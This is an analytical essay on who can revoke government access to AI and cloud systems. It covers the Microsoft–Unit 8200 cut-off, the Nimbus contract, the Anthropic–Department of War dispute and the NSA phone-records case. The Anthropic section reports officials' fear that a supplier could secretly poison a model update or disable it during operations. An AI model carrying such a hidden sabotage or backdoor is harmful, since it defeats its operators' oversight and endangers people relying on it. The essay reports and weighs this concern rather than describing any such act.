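On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court voted six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* to overrule *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). The earlier decision had upheld Congress's rule that members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, could be dismissed only for cause, such as neglect of duty. President Trump had dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter despite that rule. The president can now dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies without cause, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

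Defenders of the ruling start with the constitutional text, which vests "the executive Power" in a single president. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that several delegates in 1787 wanted a council because they feared a single executive would become a monarch, but "unity won out" (quoted in Lucas and O’Neil, 2026, *Supreme Court Deals Massive Blow to the Deep State*). One person cannot carry out every law, so the president must act through subordinates. If the president cannot dismiss them, they exercise power that no elected person controls. The power to remove them keeps them, in Roberts's words, "accountable to the President, and the President to the people". Madison made much the same argument in the first Congress in 1789. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, points out that any president has this power, so a new one can remove officials who obstruct the policies that voters have just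 chosen.

Applied to AI, this strengthens the democratic objection to letting an independent official switch off a system such as ICE's facial recognition. However, voters can hold a president responsible only for systems they know about. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting from an earlier order in the case, warned that the president could use removals to end the agencies' independence and their balance between the parties, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*.

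Under the ruling, a president who wants an agency to keep a system can dismiss a revoker inside the executive branch and appoint someone who will restore access. The threat of dismissal may be enough to keep a revoker from acting. A lower official with stronger job protection would still usually work under an agency head whom the president can dismiss. Dismissing an official can hurt a president politically. When Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him in 1973, the attorney general and his deputy left office rather than carry it out, and calls for impeachment grew. But Nixon faced that backlash because the dismissal was public and everyone knew what the prosecutor was investigating.

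The Court left some offices outside the president's control. Roberts accepted that some offices Congress creates lack executive power, and gave the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as examples, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). He also wrote, as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*, that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". Congress could therefore give GAO more staff and clearances to inspect AI systems, but it probably could not let GAO order an agency to stop using one. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court struck down a law that let the head of GAO dictate spending cuts to the executive branch. It held that deciding how to carry out a law is executive work, which Congress cannot give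 to an official it can remove.

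## Microsoft, Israel's Unit 8200 and the Nimbus contract

Israeli ministers cannot dismiss an American company's managers. In September 2025 Microsoft, which sells cloud computing and AI to Israel's military, cut off some of those services after finding signs that a unit had used them for mass surveillance. It was the first big US technology company known to have done so during the Gaza war, according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. Google and Amazon supply Israel under a different contract, and leaked documents suggest that they gave up the right to do the same.

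### What Unit 8200 kept on Microsoft's servers

Unit 8200 is Israel's signals intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the NSA. Its own servers had room for the phone calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won support for a separate area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The unit then began storing the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. This account comes from +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with *The Guardian* and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. The reporters drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence.

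By July 2025, Microsoft's data centres in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or about 200 million hours of audio, though the reporters could not tell how much belonged to Unit 8200. *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (Associated Press, 2025) reports that the military also used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, which it then checked against its own AI targeting systems. Intelligence sources told +972 that officers had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza and to find grounds for arrests in the West Bank. Several also said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

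Microsoft replied that it had worked with the unit on cybersecurity and had never known of any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data. Microsoft's later findings are hard to reconcile with that denial.

### From the May review to the September cut-off

Microsoft had already looked into the Israeli military's use of its products once. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the military's use had soared after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to find out more. On May 15, after interviews with dozens of employees, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service, or that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see what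 customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

*The Guardian* and its partners published their investigation on August 6. Nine days later, Microsoft announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling. On September 25, with the review unfinished, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had switched off some services used by one part of Israel's defence ministry. He did not name the unit, but press reports identified it as Unit 8200. Smith said the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

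Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions (accounts through which a customer orders cloud services) and the storage and AI services attached to them. It left the rest of its business with the ministry in place. Smith said its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue, and the military kept hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. When the Associated Press asked how Microsoft would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of those, the company would not answer. Hossam Nasr, an organiser of the staff campaign No Azure for Apartheid who had lost his job at Microsoft, called the decision an unprecedented win but complained that it covered only a few services to one unit.

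Microsoft's terms forbid certain uses, but the company can block them only by disabling accounts. A customer with hundreds of accounts can resume the same work under another one, and Microsoft will notice only if the new activity shows up in its billing or storage figures.

### Why Microsoft needed journalists

The reviewers examined financial statements, internal documents, emails and other business records. Microsoft does not read its customers' files in this kind of investigation, and Covington did not read them either. The reviewers could see how much storage the ministry was using and in which country, but not whether the files were recordings of phone calls. Smith thanked *The Guardian*, whose sources outside the company had information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments.

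Such a rule is reasonable, because hospitals and banks would hesitate to store records with a company that opened them whenever it suspected something, and a supplier willing to read one government's files might come under pressure to read everyone's. But the rule also prevents Microsoft from directly detecting the mass surveillance it prohibits. In this case, the revocation resulted from a newspaper article published more than three years after the unit reportedly began storing the calls.

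Privacy only partly explains why the May review found nothing. The evidence Microsoft cited in September came from its own records, and the company presumably held much of it in May. After the August article, the reviewers knew what to look for. Some employees may also have known more than headquarters did. Microsoft engineers worked with Unit 8200 daily, and some were veterans of the unit. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew the unit had run out of space for audio files, and that "you don't have to be a genius" to work out the rest.

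In spring 2026, Microsoft sent a team to Israel to find out whether its local office had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Globes reported that the team was also examining other military units. The head of the office, Alon Haimovich, left in May, as did several managers in its governance department.

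Covington's factual findings did not change after September. In June 2026 the company published Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which promised five improvements:

- stricter human rights checks before it signs national security contracts;
- a review of how it manages employees' security clearances outside the United States;
- periodic reviews of its policies as circumstances change;
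- clearer guidance for staff on acceptable use;
- more ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous channel.

The changes to clearances and reporting address the apparent problem most directly, since a clearance can prevent an employee from telling managers abroad what a customer is doing. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) pointed out that the summary leaves out the departures in Israel and that nobody had examined what the military stored. Microsoft will therefore still depend on someone reporting how a customer uses its services.

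### Where the data and the work went

The unit had fifty days between the article and the cut-off. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had kept up to 8,000 terabytes of data in a Dutch data centre and hurriedly moved it after publication, possibly to Amazon. Neither Amazon nor the military commented. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites Israeli news outlets that quoted military officials as saying the unit had expected Microsoft's decision and backed up the data first. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the decision had not damaged the military's operational capabilities.

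The officials' account is plausible, though they had an obvious motive to play down the loss. Moving that much data and rebuilding the tools around it must have taken some work, but storage is a fairly standard product. One source told +972 that the unit could have bought its own servers for significantly less than it paid Microsoft. Other sources said that military servers alone could not hold the calls, in which case the unit would have needed another cloud company.

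By May 2026, defence computing units had also moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, Globes reported, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as desktop software. The ministry's contract with Microsoft is due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue on a smaller scale. According to Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*, Microsoft imposed no wider sanctions on the ministry.

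Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance, but there is no public evidence that this stopped the programme. The decision may have made it more expensive, and it gave other suppliers' customers some reason to expect those suppliers to enforce their terms. Israel had prepared for such enforcement four years earlier in its contract with Google and Amazon.

### The Nimbus contract

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract, called Project Nimbus, to provide cloud and AI services to Israel's government, including its security services and military. The contract runs for an initial seven years and requires the companies to build data centres inside Israel. According to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, the companies may not shut down their services in the country or deny them to particular government bodies. The second restriction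 would rule out roughly what Microsoft did to Unit 8200.

*‘No Restrictions’ and a Secret ‘Wink’* (Abraham, 2025) describes the Nimbus contract using leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents. The officials who drafted it worried that a foreign court might order Google and Amazon to stop serving Israel, or that the companies might give in to pressure from employees or shareholders. Under the leaked terms, the companies may not suspend or restrict Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. If they do, they face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. Israel may use any service as long as it obeys Israeli law, respects copyright and does not resell the technology.

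The documents also describe a secret warning system. If a foreign court or police force obtained Israel's data and forbade the company to tell Israel, the company would send Israel a payment within 24 hours. The amount would correspond to the foreign country's telephone code, so 1,000 shekels meant the United States (+1) and 3,900 meant Italy (+39). If even the coded amount would break the gag order, the company would pay 100,000 shekels instead. Israeli officials noted that these demands might conflict with US law. The payment would warn Israel that investigators were collecting evidence, which might later lead a court to restrict its access.

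Amazon and Google both denied evading the law. Amazon said it had no process for getting round its confidentiality obligations. Google called the accusations false and said the idea that it was involved in illegal activity was "absurd". According to Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts*, Google added that a request for proposals, in which a government invites bids, does not reflect the final contract. Israel's Finance Ministry rejected as baseless the suggestion that it compels companies to break the law.

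These denials mostly concern the secret payments. On suspension, Google said that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus, but would not say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Abraham reports that the leak included a finalised version of the contract. If authentic, that version answers Google's point about the request for proposals. The Finance Ministry said that both companies are "bound by stringent contractual obligations" protecting Israel's vital interests, but gave no details. The contract therefore seems likely to bar suspension, although neither company has confirmed it.

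Such a clause removes the supplier's legal right to revoke access but not its technical ability to do so. Google and Amazon still run the service and could in principle turn it off, but they would have to pay expensive penalties, and Israeli courts could probably order staff at the local data centres to keep the centres running.

In November 2026 *The Guardian* reported that in early 2024 the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv, to use the company's facial recognition software. Amazon replied that it had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. Microsoft had said much the same about its customers' content, but it was free to act once journalists supplied the missing information. If the leaked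 Nimbus terms are accurate, Amazon's contract does not leave it free to do the same.

### A foreign switch over national security

Many Israelis saw Microsoft's decision as a threat. *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security*, an opinion article from the Israel Democracy Institute, argues that a compliance officer abroad should not be able to disable a country's defences. It warns that the military's command systems, mapping tools and air-raid alert apps also depend on commercial clouds, so a supplier that can withdraw intelligence tools could withdraw these systems during a war. The article urges Israel to build its own capacity, or at least to demand ironclad contractual guarantees.

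The worry is reasonable for services such as air-raid alerts, where a sudden stop could kill people. But Microsoft did not disrupt Israel's cyber-defences, and the military said it could do without the storage and analysis that the company disabled. Microsoft also invited the ministry to show that its use had complied with Microsoft's terms. The article is probably wrong about Nimbus too. It assumes that Google and Amazon could enforce their acceptable use policies, but the leaked Nimbus terms forbid them from doing so.

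Declining to work for an army is also different from controlling it. Microsoft did not order Israel to delete the recordings or stop intercepting calls, and Israel could continue with another supplier. The democratic objection to company power is also weaker here, because the Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank whose calls the unit recorded cannot vote in Israeli elections.

Berger argues for supplier enforcement on the grounds that the alternatives are weak. After failing to foresee the October 7 attack, Unit 8200 had strong reasons to collect more, and few officials would want to stop it. Courts in many democracies defer to the government on security, so a company that provides the infrastructure may be the only outsider able to refuse.

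Berger is nevertheless uneasy about that power, and asks whether Microsoft should also withdraw Word or Windows from the unit if it objects to the surveillance and not just to hosting it. Frequent cut-offs might also lead security agencies to avoid private suppliers altogether. In November 2026 Israel's AI chief, Erez Askal, warned against relying on foreign AI companies, and a state that takes that advice will no longer have an outside supplier that can refuse to serve it. Berger recommends that companies publish clear rules in advance. That would help governments plan, but it would not help a company find out when a government had broken the rules.

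Supplier enforcement is easiest to defend when it stops only the abusive use and does not endanger people who rely on the system. It is a poor substitute for a court or regulator, because a company can enforce only its own contracts.

### How independent a supplier is

Microsoft did not answer to Israel's government, but it gained from continued use. In 2023 it expected its work with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Microsoft was large enough to afford losing this revenue, but a small supplier with one large government customer might not survive cutting that customer off. Competition also favours suppliers that give up the power to refuse service. Microsoft bid for Nimbus and reportedly lost partly because it would not accept some of Israel's terms.

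Employees and investors pushed Microsoft in the other direction. Staff interrupted Nadella's speech at a company conference, and 60 investors holding $80 million in shares asked Microsoft to review how it monitors customers' misuse of AI. Such pressure can make a supplier more willing to confront a customer, but it depends on publicity, so it is unlikely to arise when the press doesn't report an abuse. Staff can also be close to the customer, as Unit 8200 veterans at Microsoft were, and companies can discourage staff from speaking. Breese credits Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind who objected to Nimbus, with helping to force Google to retreat from gagging former employees.

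The laws of the countries where a supplier operates matter as much. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws that require companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations could lead to orders restricting services to Israel. The military's data was in the Netherlands and Ireland, which put Microsoft at risk of European lawsuits and fines, and Ynet reported that the company feared them. Building the Nimbus data centres in Israel reduced that kind of risk.

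Under the Nimbus contract, Google and Amazon remained subject to US authority because they are US companies. American law enforcement can compel a US cloud company to hand over data it stores abroad, and Berger suggests that Congress could give the federal government a say in decisions to cut off foreign security agencies. The government could use that say to restrain a foreign government or to stop a company from cutting off an ally. A US agency that buys from a US company has more leverage than Israel had over Microsoft, because the agency belongs to the government whose laws the company must obey.

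## Anthropic and the US Department of War

Early in 2026 the US Department of War excluded Anthropic from its supply chain because the company would not let the department use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. Israel did not have this kind of leverage over Microsoft. Two federal courts, applying different laws, have since ruled on the exclusion, one in favor of Anthropic and one in favor of the department.

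### Two limits and a new contract clause

Before the dispute, the department seems to have been satisfied with Claude. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the undisputed facts set out by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed military users to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

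In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's own platforms. The department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he was right, a promise to obey the law would not have protected Americans from such surveillance.

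On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". But he said other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause.

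Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later pointed out that these threats conflict, because the Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security and the designation would treat it as a danger.

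Amodei refused on February 26. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Department of War and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Several civilian agencies stopped using Claude that day or the following week.

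On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws. The two sides were still negotiating, and on March 4 Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the assessment of the risk Anthropic posed while negotiating its contract, emailed Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here." Days after the designation, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

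### What Anthropic could control

The department ran Claude in an isolated deployment, so Anthropic could neither see nor stop a breach of its two limits. Lin also found that a deployed model does not change by itself. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before the department uses it.

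The department already had a working model, so it did not need the Defense Production Act to keep that model running. The Act would have mattered for future versions and for removing the contractual limits.

Michael initially warned, in a memo dated March 2, that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He made a similar claim in a court declaration on March 17, but a week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers eventually told Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern", and that the department worried instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" an update.

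The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which heard the other case, relied on Anthropic's control over new versions of Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The military will need better models, and Anthropic decides how to train them.

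Training determines much of what AI models, including the government version of Claude, will refuse to do. Anthropic could train the next version to refuse tasks the company objects to, or it could decline to deliver a new version.

But it would be a slow way to stop an abuse, because the department decides when to install a new version and can keep the old one while it looks for another supplier. Secret tampering could do damage faster, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had attempted or planned it, or that the department's testing would miss it.

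### Two courts and two statutes

The case split in two because Hegseth had used two laws. The first, section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces, dates from 2011 and covers the department's national security systems. Anthropic challenged the designation under that law in California, together with the president's order and the ban on dealings with contractors. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies across federal procurement, and challenges under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

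Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on March 26. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to temporarily block the 2018 Act designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the department.

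| Question | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| What is a supply chain risk? | An "adversary" may sabotage or covertly subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive |
| Does Anthropic qualify? | No. It openly insisted on contract terms | Yes. It shapes how each version of Claude behaves |
| Did officials punish protected speech? | Yes. They retaliated for public criticism | No. They acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
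| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No. It should have had notice and a chance to respond first | Yes. Urgency justified hearing from it afterwards |
| Did the department need to try milder measures? | It had to consider them, and nothing showed that it had | It could make a "clean break" without examining every use of Claude |
| What happens now? | The section 3252 designation, the president's order and the contractor ban have no effect | The exclusion under the 2018 Act stands |

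Part of the difference comes from the statutes. Congress used the word "adversary" in section 3252's definition and the broader "any person" in the 2018 Act's. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, but Katsas wrote that the broader one "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The courts' disagreement about free speech is harder to explain that way, because the same First Amendment applied in both cases. Lin relied on the officials' words, including Michael's statement that the risk grew because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two limits had been in place for two years without the department treating them as a security risk. The department's lawyers also argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model regardless of its contract, and Lin took this as a concession that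 accepting the clause on February 27 would not have saved the company.

The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute. The timing gives that finding some support, because Hegseth threatened the designation in a meeting about the disputed clause, two days before Amodei publicly refused to accept the clause. But a contract dispute with the military does not explain why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor could not buy it for unrelated work. The department conceded that no statute authorised the contractor ban. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion, and the contract dispute may explain that exclusion while retaliation explains the rest.

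Lin thought that advance notice would have let Anthropic correct the department's mistaken belief that there was a back door. The D.C. Circuit noted that the department sent Anthropic its evidence on March 19 and considered the company's response, and that Hegseth confirmed his decision on June 3. The majority concluded that asking Anthropic earlier would not have changed the outcome. That may be right, but a supplier that gets its hearing only after the cut-off loses customers while it waits.

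Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit. She read "manipulate" in the 2018 Act as covering only deceptive and subversive acts, because it appears alongside words such as "sabotage". She did not think Congress meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

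On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would agree, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the department must keep Claude out of its information systems, including those that contractors supply, but civilian agencies may use it.

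### The department's case

Hegseth appealed to democratic accountability, saying that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Neither Congress nor the courts had adopted Anthropic's two limits as law.

The department also argued that a supplier's restrictions could endanger an operation. Katsas's majority opinion, quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), described "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Michael recalled Anthropic's leaders saying at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Few commanders would want to depend on a phone call to a company during an attack, though Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility.

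A second incident worried officials more. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir, a data analysis company, and the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the conversation raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin noted that Michael had not identified anything the company did to stop it. Still, a supplier that asks such questions might raise objections before a later operation.

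Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to choose a different supplier, which Lin accepted it may do, but a much weaker reason to stop Anthropic from selling to a housing regulator.

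### The case for supplier limits

Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare rests largely on technical knowledge. Amodei told the department that his proposals came from understanding how the models behave, including how they fail, and not from "second-guessing" its operational expertise. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer may know when its aircraft is unsafe even though it knows less than its customers about fighting wars. Such a limit could be temporary, since the reason for it weakens as the models become more reliable.

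The surveillance limit depends more on a political judgment. A company has no special authority to decide what the law should be, even if, as Amodei thought, the law had fallen behind the technology. Anthropic's better argument is that nobody else was likely to object in time, because the people under surveillance might never find out and the agency would be judging its own programme. A supplier that publishes a limit in advance at least tells the government and the public what it will refuse. A published limit is also easier to plan around than case-by-case permission, so Anthropic's reported offer of real-time exceptions probably weakened its position.

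Dozens of outside groups and individuals filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. They included 149 former judges, former civilian heads of the armed services, Catholic theologians, trade associations for other technology companies, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Not all of them defended the two limits. The trade associations were worried about what the government might do to their own members.

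### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. It accepted a clause allowing "all lawful purposes", but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. After criticism, it announced stronger wording on surveillance in early March. OpenAI said it would provide the models only through the cloud, run its own safety filters and involve employees with security clearances. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's "safety layer" was "safety theater".

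If OpenAI's description is accurate, it kept a technical means of noticing and blocking forbidden uses, which Anthropic's isolated deployment lacked. OpenAI's contractual promise may be weaker than Anthropic's because it depends heavily on existing law and policy, but a modest promise with working filters could protect the public better than a strict one that nobody can check. Whether it does depends largely on whether the filters cover the department's most sensitive work and whether OpenAI would use them against the department's wishes.

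xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had agreed to the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems earlier in February. Google reportedly followed in April with a contract for "any lawful government purpose". That contract reportedly included language against mass domestic surveillance and against autonomous weapons without suitable human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

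OpenAI said that, as with any contract, it could terminate the agreement if the department broke the terms. But under an "all lawful uses" clause, a use the supplier finds abhorrent breaches the contract only if it is illegal or violates another term. The government's lawyers will usually have approved the use, and the supplier may lack the classified facts to dispute their view. Standard federal procurement contracts also require a supplier to keep working while a dispute is pending, although some military technology agreements fall outside those rules. A right to terminate is therefore likely to be most useful after a court or an inspector has found wrongdoing.

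The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the civilian government, proposed a similar clause in March 2026. Its draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It would also have forbidden the AI to refuse requests on the basis of the supplier's own policies. The first provision would have taken away the supplier's legal power to withdraw its AI over a lawful use, much as the leaked Nimbus terms do for Israel's suppliers. The second would have limited the supplier's control over how the model behaves, which was the only influence Anthropic kept over Claude once it was running on the department's networks.

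### The cost of refusing

Anthropic refused to widen what the department could do with Claude, but never revoked its access. The government then decided to stop using Claude, while demanding that Anthropic keep supplying it for up to six months. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. The case is therefore good evidence about what a government can do to a supplier that refuses a demand, but weak evidence about whether a supplier can stop an abuse.

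Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue alone, at least ten times the most it could have earned from its $200 million agreement with the department. It said it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

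These are the company's own estimates, and they assume that every measure stayed in force. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight, because by then her March order had blocked most of the measures. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* noted that agencies and contractors had reportedly been allowed to keep using Claude after that order. The courts thus prevented much of the harm that Hegseth and Trump intended Anthropic to suffer for refusing, but the company had to be able to pay for two lawsuits and stay in business until it won one.

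Smaller companies may not take that risk. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the September ruling leaves contractors more uncertain about what counts as a supply chain risk. In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic argued that American companies now face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A company can still avoid the problem by not selling to the military, but a supplier that openly insists on its terms can receive the same designation as one that commits sabotage.

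The ruling may also discourage suppliers from asking how the government uses their systems. Michael cited Anthropic's questions about the operation abroad as one reason for treating the company as a risk. In an isolated deployment, asking a contractor is one of the few ways a supplier can learn of a breach.

The government's need for Anthropic's models limited how far it went against the company. Few suppliers have a product the government wants so much. In April, Anthropic discussed working with the White House on an early version of Mythos. According to news reports that month, the NSA, which is part of the Department of War, had begun using it, weeks after Hegseth called Anthropic's products a significant risk to the department's systems.

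## The US surveillance court and the NSA's phone records, 2009

The president cannot dismiss a federal judge, and a judge does not lose a customer by ruling against an agency. On March 2, 2009, Judge Reggie Walton of the surveillance court, who in 2025 ruled for the dismissed members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, barred the NSA from freely searching its database of Americans' phone records. The court restored that access six months later. The government declassified the main documents in 2013, and they give an unusually full account of both decisions.

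### The court and the programme

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978, and the Chief Justice picks its members from sitting federal judges. The judges normally hear only from the government, because telling a suspect about the surveillance would defeat it.

From May 2006, the court ordered phone companies to send the NSA their call records every day, under a law that lets the FBI demand business records for terrorism investigations. The records did not include what callers said. Judges had to renew the authority about every 90 days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, so collection would end if the court did nothing.

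Nearly all the records concerned people whom the FBI was not investigating. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), Walton wrote that this would ordinarily be reason enough to refuse the government's request. The court had agreed because officials swore that the records were vital to finding terrorists, and because the NSA promised to search them only under strict conditions. The NSA could search for a number only if it had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion", meaning a suspicion based on specific facts, that the number was associated with a terrorist group named in the order. Analysts could then look up that number's contacts, the contacts' contacts, and one step further. The suspicion rule was the main protection for everyone else in the database.

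### The alert list

Before the first order, the NSA had built an "alert list" of phone numbers and other identifiers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Software compared each day's incoming records with the list and flagged matches. On January 15, 2009, the list held 17,835 identifiers, and 1,935 of them (about 11%) met the suspicion standard. The NSA had been checking Americans' records against thousands of unapproved identifiers every day for more than two and a half years.

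According to the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009), the software automatically traced contacts in the phone database only from approved identifiers. Staff treated matches with unapproved identifiers as a sign that a number might deserve a closer look. The NSA's lawyers had accepted this arrangement because the court's order restricted access to "archived data", which they took to exclude newly arrived records. Walton wrote that this interpretation "strains credulity". Since the NSA chose when to archive a record, the interpretation would have let it choose when the rule applied.

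The agency had also misdescribed the list to the court. In August 2006 it reported that all the foreign numbers on the list had met the standard, and every later report included a similar description. The NSA lawyer who drafted the first report had asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected it. In December 2008 the NSA also told the court that the list held 27,090 identifiers, but that figure came from a different table. Because the programme's authorisation expired regularly, the judges had many chances to end it, but each time they were relying on the same false account.

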